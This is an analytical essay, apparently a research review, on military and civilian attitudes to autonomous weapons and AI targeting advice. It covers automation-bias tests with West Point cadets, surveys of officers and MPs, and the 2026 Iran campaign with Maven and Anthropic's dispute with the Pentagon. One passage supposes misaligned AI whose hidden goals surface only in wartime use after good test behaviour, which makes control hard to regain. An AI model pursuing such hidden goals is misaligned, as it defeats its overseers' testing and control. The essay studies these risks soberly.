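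The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had turned it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would have made the final decision with the leadership presumed dead.

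Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain, with 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 citizens in February 2024 and 117 MPs in October 2024. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that he had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Putin kept control of the launch in one variant, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile or aircraft.

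Each citizen read one of these two variants. Because so few MPs took part, each MP read both, in random order, to make the results more precise. The table shows the average answers.

| British MPs' answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
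| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation affected the public's estimates of nuclear risk more than the MPs'. In the first public experiment, it added more than 12 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon after NATO crossed the line. Among MPs it made almost no difference. Citizens also thought that automation made an accidental launch, one that happens even though NATO has not crossed the line, more likely. The increase was more than 13 points in the first experiment and was also significant in the second. Among MPs the difference was under 2 points and not significant.

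The sample of MPs was small, but the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the public's. When Schwartz and Horowitz compared the human-controlled threat with the vague warning, a difference of only 3.6 points was significant among the MPs, so an effect of 13 points on a similar scale should have been easy to detect. This is fairly good evidence of a response gap, which was uncommon in Kertzer's comparisons.

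Its size is less certain. Participants in the first public experiment were told that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and the 13 points come from this stronger wording. The researchers dropped the sentence from the second public experiment and from the MPs' version because a real system might include some way to stop it. MPs also read both variants, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers and so reduced the difference between their responses to the two.

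It is even harder to compare how likely each group thought a deliberate nuclear attack was. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast the MPs' figure of about 40% with the majority of the public who believed that Putin would act on an explicit threat. But the MPs' figure is the average of the chances they estimated, while the public's figure of 56% is the share of people who put the chance above 50%, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

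Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith than the public in the testing that a government would do before relying on such a system. Or MPs may think a human leader is just as likely to blunder. Both machines and people made mistakes in 1983. A Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Also that year, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise, partly because its officials had fed a computer program selective data that confirmed their fears.

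Despite giving similar estimates of the danger, MPs were about 9 points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated than when he controlled the launch himself. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could reason with, and uncertainty about a nuclear war is a good reason to avoid risks. Or they may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. Even so, the average answer still favored defending Estonia.

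The finding suggests only that fear of a malfunction, one common objection to automated weapons, may matter less to legislators than to voters. It doesn't show whether MPs would approve of automating British weapons, because the questions concern an enemy's system, and someone who doubts that automation causes accidents may still think it wrong.

It might carry more weight with specialists. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt's survey of 85 experts from around the world, in which a large majority believed that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. The question covered emerging technologies in general, so the experts and MPs may not disagree. Governments have been cautious in public, and China, France, Britain and the United States have all committed to limiting AI in the control of nuclear weapons. But a few American analysts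 have argued that the United States may need its own automated system to guarantee retaliation if an attack left no time for a human decision.

### Is there a level gap?

No study supports the claim that elites accept fully autonomous lethal force more readily, or less readily, than the public. The 2007 survey asked the right groups, but its samples were too unrepresentative and its answers are too old to show a difference. Schwartz and Horowitz's comparison is recent and has a good sample of legislators, but it measures fear of a Russian weapon and includes no officers.

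Comparing separate surveys of officers and the public would not settle this either. Changing the wording of the question moved Americans' apparent opinion by 2.4 points on a 7-point scale, while differences in hawkishness and the share of men might separate officers from the public by only about 0.2 points. Differences in wording between surveys would hide a gap that small.

Researchers could settle the matter by asking serving officers to rate the autonomous defence system that Jungherr and colleagues described, in the same words and in the same month as a public sample. Answers to that question vary widely, so the officer sample would have to be large. With 1,000 American civilians, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.4 points with 117 officers and 0.2 with about 600. Surveying 600 officers is realistic, since the Triangle Institute surveyed 2,901 officers and cadets in 1998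 and 1999.

The survey would be more useful if it also varied the weapon's accuracy and whether the enemy was using similar weapons. Officers' and citizens' answers might both start near the middle of the scale, then diverge as the weapon became more effective or the war more desperate. A single question in peacetime would miss that difference. It would also miss how officers behave when a person is still formally in charge and a machine only gives advice, which is how armies already use AI.

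## Do officers trust AI targeting advice more than civilians do?

An officer may believe that only humans should decide whom to kill and still approve every target that a decision-support system recommends, which in practice leaves the decisions to the software. Asking people whether they approve of autonomous weapons doesn't measure this, because following advice depends partly on habit and attention. A better method is to give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it.

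Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested West Point cadets and civilians of similar age and education, and found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice less often. No such test of serving officers seems to exist, so the evidence about them comes from surveys in which they report how much they trust AI.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that advice when it is right. Either mistake can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. Standard practice was to follow the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According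 to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Officers can approve a wrong target or reject a correct one, and avoiding one error can make the other more common. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who approves every recommendation accepts all 50 wrong targets. A more sceptical officer might catch 40 of them but also reject 95 of the 950 correct targets. Commanders in a hurry may notice the 95 missed targets more than the 40 avoided mistakes.

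Time also limits how much people can check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a 12-hour shift, that would leave about 43 seconds for each one.

### The aircraft test

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets, 45% of those invited, took an online test for a tiny bonus in their international relations course. They had to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's, using a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape.

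After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet saw ten aircraft, for 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the image obscured. The cadet chose "friendly" or "enemy", usually then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. Some recommendations came from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training", others from one that was still being tested. The advice was right about half the time.

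The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries took the same test in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check whether the advice was right.

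| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
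| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. Its figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95% ranges, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. But the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total, so their exact rate is uncertain.

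The last two rows show that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two kinds of source. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made little difference to either group. Relying on a description of testing is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from relying on it. In war, an officer who relies on such a description also has to trust whoever wrote it.

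In general, cadets trusted AI only slightly more than civilians did, averaging 0.61 versus 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kahn and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but they counted each person ten times, once for each round. If they had counted each person once, the difference would have been within the range expected by chance.

The two groups did differ on some points, including whether AI is more accurate than humans. Civilians who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

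### Did both groups reject good advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than civilians, but concluded that they did not. The figures of about 45% for both groups are inconclusive because they probably include people who had no reason to change their answer.

If the AI was right in half of the rounds, 45% of all rounds is 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Participants are unlikely to have given a wrong answer and then refused to correct it that often, so the 45% seems to include cases where they kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

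Cadets were better at the task, which affects the comparison. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, and civilians 52%. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, then in 100 rounds with correct advice, cadets would have been right at first in 77 and wrong in 23. They kept their answer in about 89, so they would have rejected the correction in about 12 of those 23 rounds, or about half. Civilians would have been wrong at first in 48 and kept their answer in about 90, so they would have rejected about 38 of the 48 corrections, or about four-fifths.

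On these assumptions, cadets were less averse to good advice and less prone to follow bad advice. The calculation is rough because the test rounds, unlike the practice rounds, had a time limit.

### Why the cadets may have done better

The civilians' practice score of 52% suggests that many were guessing or not paying attention, since guessing between two answers would give a score of 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from anyone who might know better. The gap between officers and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill or effort.

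West Point also teaches its cadets about AI, and they knew more about it than the civilians did. But knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other differences, so it does not explain the cadets' advantage. Their training in making decisions might explain it, and so might the academy's selection of applicants. Unlike Bell's work on law-of-war training, this study can't separate the two, because it tested each cadet only once.

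The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The three years between the two surveys are another problem, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made AI tools familiar to many students. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But their civilians were university-educated people under 26, who are more likely than most to have started using chatbots.

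In the nine-country study, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Civilians tested in 2025 might therefore have done better or worse than those tested in 2022. The civilians also came from countries as different as Sweden, China and the United States, and the adjusted estimates do not account for nationality.

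Despite these weaknesses, the results count against an assumption in the earlier study. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would identify aircraft in a real conflict. If cadets respond much as those people would, a public sample could exaggerate how often soldiers would follow a faulty system.

### How different would a real war be?

The test probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in a war, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This kind of independent checking is a recommended remedy for automation bias. A real system might not require it, and an officer who sees a target only after the software has marked it has no earlier judgement to defend.

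The AI in the test was also no more accurate than chance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system be right 200 times in a row may barely check its next recommendation.

A wing shape is also easy to check against a guide. A claim that a particular building is a headquarters would be much harder to check, since it may be based on thousands of intercepted messages. Checking such a claim is closer to the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues excluded from their main comparison. The test also covered only wrong advice, not cases where a system fails to raise an alarm and its operator does nothing.

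Nobody in the test was under fire, tired or responsible for the result. Stress might make officers rely more on the software, or reject it, as the crew of the Vincennes did. An article in the US Army War College's journal War Room (2026) predicts that overloaded officers will approve decisions in bundles and defer too much to AI. Cadets who resist wrong advice once in a while might not keep resisting it all day.

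Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even a careful officer who followed such procedures could hit the wrong target, and the cause would be the procedures rather than the officer's automation bias.

### What raises senior officers' trust

Colonels and naval captains decide how their units use AI, so their views currently matter more than cadets'. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports how nine features of a military AI system affected the officers' trust in it.

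Nearly a hundred officers read about a large war against an equally powerful enemy, in which the US Army used a new AI system. The system's features varied at random, and each officer rated nine versions from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", giving more than 800 ratings. Lushenko converted the five-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so each step is worth 0.25.

| Feature of the AI system | Compared with | Change in trust |
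|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| Large contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties reduced trust by more than one step, while no other feature in the table changed it by as much as half a step. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Another would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Most Americans seemed to accept more civilian casualties per soldier saved in Sagan and Valentino's research, but this is one officer's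 opinion.

It made little difference to officers' trust whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China, Russia or an ally also had it. In Horowitz's earlier experiments, other countries' progress made the American public keener to develop autonomous weapons. Officers and the public may not actually differ here, because people can want a weapon that an enemy has without being more confident that it works.

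Officers and the public seem to agree on precision and human control. Lushenko cites studies in which both raised Americans' support for military AI. The two groups may differ on regulation, since Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that it had no effect on public support. But those studies mostly measured support, while Lushenko's survey measured trust, so this comparison is not a paired experiment.

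The officers' average trust was around 0.65, above neutral, although Lushenko describes them as sceptical. Even for systems with the highest civilian casualties, trust averaged 0.47, close to neutral.

He also presents the survey as evidence about AI advice on strategy, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the scenario doesn't fit that description well. It involves a system that Army units use in a war, and features such as precision and the number of soldiers saved suit a battlefield weapon better than software that advises a president. In an earlier article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko described what appears to be the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. The two articles give the same month, colleges and nine features, and share some quotations, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

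In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept less accurate ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This is consistent with the West Point result, because someone can accept a system that makes mistakes and still be good at spotting them. So cadets who resist wrong advice may not demand accurate systems.

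### Supporting systems they do not trust

Senior officers may approve an AI system without believing it works reliably. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes a separate experiment at the same colleges. Officers read about an AI system that helped with either battlefield decisions or strategy, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a version that specified neither its use nor its oversight. All rated their trust in the system and their support for it from 1 to 5.

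Officers' trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group when AI shaped strategy under machine oversight, and 10.5% lower when it did so under human oversight. Support followed much the same pattern, except that support for AI in battlefield decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group. Officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to accept kinds of warfare they don't believe in. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* with Sparrow and Henschke, he said senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their superiors describe AI as essential to staying ahead of an enemy.

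A less troubling explanation is that officers' support for using a system depends on the alternatives as well as on whether they trust it to do what it should. An officer might think that an air-defence system makes too many mistakes and still want it if incoming missiles leave no time for a human to react.

Distrust among senior officers is a weak safeguard against automation bias. A general who doubts a system may still approve it because the army needs speed, and the captain who uses it may take that approval as a sign that its recommendations are sound.

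### Ground controllers and drones

Soldiers also distrusted drones, an earlier technology piloted remotely by humans. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed Americans who coordinate air strikes with ground forces, including joint terminal attack controllers, and published the results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 as "Why Don't Troops Trust Drones". The controllers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators in particular contested the findings.

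People flew those drones remotely, so the controllers were not rejecting a machine's judgement. They may have thought that pilots overhead could see the battle better, or would try harder because they shared some of the danger. If so, officers might still prefer a person for some tasks even after an AI system had proved more accurate.

The preference was also strongest when a mistake could kill their own side. Officers may be just as careful about AI advice on targets near their own troops, but they might check less carefully when only foreign civilians are nearby. Lushenko's officers cared a great deal about civilian casualties, but the scenarios told them how many to expect. An officer reviewing a real recommendation would have only an estimate, possibly from the same software.

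### What soldiers want from autonomous armaments

Soldiers who would work with autonomous weapons disagree widely about them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, gathered the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Some would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, select and attack targets by itself. Like the public, they were generally more comfortable with non-lethal tasks such as surveillance.

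Mezzacappa and colleagues, who work for the US Army's weapons developers, used four questionnaires with between 10 and 140 respondents each. They had no civilian sample, and they could collect little information about the soldiers, so the results don't show whether officers and enlisted soldiers differed.

In written answers, soldiers said a system should distinguish friends from enemies with at least 90% accuracy, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians. But when asked in one questionnaire how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report, they answered between 70% and 80% on average.

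These standards may conflict. If a system's stated confidence is accurate, it is wrong about one in four of the targets it rates at 75%. A soldier who fires at that level would accept far more mistakes than the 90% standard allows. The soldiers may have had less serious actions in mind, such as tracking a possible target, and only 22 people answered the main questionnaire on confidence. Still, someone can demand high accuracy in principle and accept much less when a system shows them a confidence score.

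The soldiers also wanted an emergency stop, an explanation of how the system reached its conclusion, and its record of successes and failures on similar missions. They most valued their own experience of a system in difficult conditions, then other soldiers' experience, and they wanted independent test results too. West Point cadets gave more weight to advice from a well-tested source, so access to honest test results might affect how soldiers use AI as much as their general attitudes do.

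## Who would resist handing targeting decisions to AI in a major war?

American forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and recommends what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 targets after a month. Commanders still gave the orders, so Maven is a decision-support system. But it did much of the searching and sorting, and an army that wanted to go faster could let it approve some targets too.

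Handing targeting decisions to AI could cause more wrong strikes and leave nobody clearly answerable for them. A hurried handover could also put weapons under the control of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In a major war, each side would fear that the other could strike faster, and might give its software more authority before testing it properly. Many headquarters might use the same model, so a flaw in its goals would affect all of them, and the flaw might appear only in use, even if the model had behaved well in tests. Taking back control would then mean slowing down in the middle of the war.

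Researchers disagree about how likely such hidden goals are, but the rest of the argument also applies to ordinary software faults. There is already some evidence that taking back control would be hard. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. An army that has moved the rest of those people to other work can't quickly return to the old method.

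### The leader who sets the policy

A president or prime minister can forbid the military to delegate targeting decisions to AI with a single order. American policy already requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The requirement comes from a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

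Researchers have not surveyed presidents about handing targeting decisions to AI. The nearest evidence, which is weak, comes from British MPs, who thought automation added little to the danger of a Russian nuclear threat. Fear of a malfunction might therefore not be enough to make a leader refuse.

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy and told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This removed limits that suppliers might otherwise impose, but it did not hand any decision to software.

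Experience in Iran might make a later leader less keen to hand targeting decisions to AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

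Relying on that lesson would be a mistake, though, because the United States could have bombed Iran more slowly at little risk to itself. In a war with China, an enemy missile launcher that survives for another hour might sink a ship, so even a leader who doubts that speed wins wars may want to strike quickly for defence.

### The commander who sets the rules

Commanders decide how confident the software must be before troops act on a recommendation, who has to review it, and how many civilian deaths to accept. They can therefore delegate a great deal to the software without changing the formal rule that a human approves each strike.

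Israel's use of Lavender, a system for searching databases of suspected fighters in Gaza, shows how much depends on these settings. Early reports suggested operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system rates 400 possible targets at 90% confidence or higher, and that 5% of those are wrong. A commander who approves only these will make 20 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 75% adds 600 targets, of which 18% are wrong, for a total of 128 mistakes. The commander now has two and a half times as many targets and more than six times as many mistakes, but the operators' job looks the same as before.

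The senior American officers in Lushenko's surveys trusted AI systems less if the systems killed many civilians, but sometimes supported systems they did not fully trust. Such officers would probably refuse software that had visibly failed, but might accept software whose errors had not yet been discovered.

Errors may take years to come to light. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied American strikes in Somalia from Maven's early years and found that civilian harm rose after the software arrived, with no evidence that it had made strikes safer. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But the result gives no support to any commanders who expected AI to spare civilians.

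Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent it. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Commanders could insist on these features and checks, but they are mostly under pressure to be faster. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, has described the goal as 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The figure comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Newsbeast's Greek article *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

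### The operator who approves the target

An operator can reject any recommendation and has a legal duty to refuse an obviously unlawful order. Whether operators use that power depends partly on how much time they have. The table assumes that a team of 20, the size of the army corps's targeting team, is on duty around the clock and does nothing but review targets.

| Pace | Targets | One person's time for each target |
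|---|---|---|
| Iran after three weeks | 300–500 a day | 58–96 minutes |
| Iran on the first day | 1,000 a day | 29 minutes |
| Whitworth's goal | 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |

The figures for Iran after three weeks come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). On these assumptions, the pace in Iran left time for a careful check, but Whitworth's goal would not. Feldstein, however, told Newsweek that the time available for review was "exceedingly small". The two accounts can both be true if staff had other work or most recommendations arrived at once.

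Experiments give some reason to think operators would resist bad advice from AI. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so operators may expect less blame for hesitating than for killing the wrong people. But most American service members in one experiment said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city, even after being reminded of their duty to refuse unlawful orders. Operators who know that their superiors count the targets hit each day may also feel more need to justify rejecting a target than approving one.

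On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to Newsweek. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile was probably responsible and that the military had used out-of-date coordinates, according to American press reports cited in Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. Satellite pictures showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

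It isn't clear how much AI contributed. Some reports blame over-reliance on it, Newsbeast calls its role uncertain, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. If the coordinates were the problem, an operator could have caught the error only by looking at recent pictures of the building. An operator who trusts the database has no reason to refuse, however cautious they are about AI. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which requires access to evidence the machine did not supply.

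### Legislators

Congress can ban a weapon, set conditions on its use or refuse to fund it. European legislators' caution about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, so the votes and bills of 2026 are a better guide, at least for the United States.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. Commanders and operators would have to be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A person would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and take manual control, and the systems would have to record how they chose their targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The rules follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would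 ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the contribution of Mark Kelly, another Democrat, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force.

These rules would regulate autonomous weapons but not prevent them. A person who can stop a system does not have to approve each of its attacks. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

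No recorded vote on the bill has clearly tested support for human control. The House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Its AI provisions include a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. In the Senate, a vote on 14 July to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats, who wrote most of the language on human control, blocked the bill because of the war in Iran and the size of the budget.

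Funding decisions have mostly favored autonomy. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon group that develops and buys autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A senator can sincerely support human control of targeting and still vote for that money, because many drones still have a human pilot.

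Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Two weeks after the election, the defence bill was still unfinished and its future uncertain. More than 45 Democratic senators had already written to Hegseth demanding an explanation of the Minab strike. Their interest in oversight may be sincere, but it also suits a party in opposition. State legislators in Bram's experiments often put party advantage ahead of democratic principle, so a better test will be whether Democrats limit a president of their own party.

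### The companies that supply the AI

A company can refuse to sell to an army, write limits into its contract or train its model to decline certain tasks. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and some in the field have acted on that view.

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, which then only helped analysts search drone footage. In response, Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it dropped those restrictions several years later. Maven continued, and Palantir became its main contractor.

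The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a harder test because the military was already using Claude inside Maven. Claude lets users question Maven in ordinary language. According to press reports relayed by Money.bg, it also recommended targets, ranked them by priority and supplied coordinates. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, but they did not prevent these uses.

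Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record. On 24 February, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and the company refused on the 26th. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products hours before the bombing began. On 3 March, Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to protect government systems from sabotage. Yet according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the bombing campaign because the model was deeply built into its systems.

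Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

| Law behind the designation | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A defence procurement statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" | A federal judge in California found the designation illegal on 27 August | A permanent injunction blocks it |
| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers risks from "any person" | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September | It remains in force, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

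The government asked the full D.C. Circuit on 18 November to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

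Under the appeals court's reasoning, a supplier's limits on how the military uses its product can count as a security risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The judges accepted that a model's refusal to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths, and held that the supplier's intentions did not matter.

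Seventeen former senior national security officials asked the court to reconsider its ruling on Anthropic, arguing that it would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon argues that private companies should not constrain military action. That argument has some force in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic replies that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an engineering question that a company may be better placed to judge than a general.

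American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts the phrase "all lawful uses" has agreed to them unless Congress acts. One company's refusal achieves little if its competitors will take the work. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to replace Claude in Maven. Anthropic has so far lost business by refusing and has made the issue public, but there is no sign that its refusal has slowed AI-assisted targeting.

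### Would public unease be a barrier?

Voters can't block a particular decision to hand targeting to AI, and they will usually hear of one only after a mistake or a leak. But they can punish the leaders responsible, and officials notice. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republican defeats in November, and Newsweek describes public support for it as plunging.

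Voters could dislike the war because of fuel prices or American casualties, so falling support is not evidence that they object to Maven. The best evidence on that question is a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which fully autonomous lethal force was the least acceptable use of AI in all nine countries. This unease would be a barrier only if it persisted after a wartime government argued, as it probably would, that the weapon works better and saves soldiers' lives.

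Both arguments have swayed the public in experiments. In Press and colleagues' experiment, a small majority supported a nuclear strike when it had a better chance of success. In Horowitz's, Americans were more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so could protect troops. Nuclear weapons carry a much stronger stigma than AI does, so if a better chance of success can overcome that stigma, it could probably overcome unease about AI as well.

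Average ratings of the autonomous defence system are already slightly favourable in most countries, so a modest rise would let a government claim public backing.

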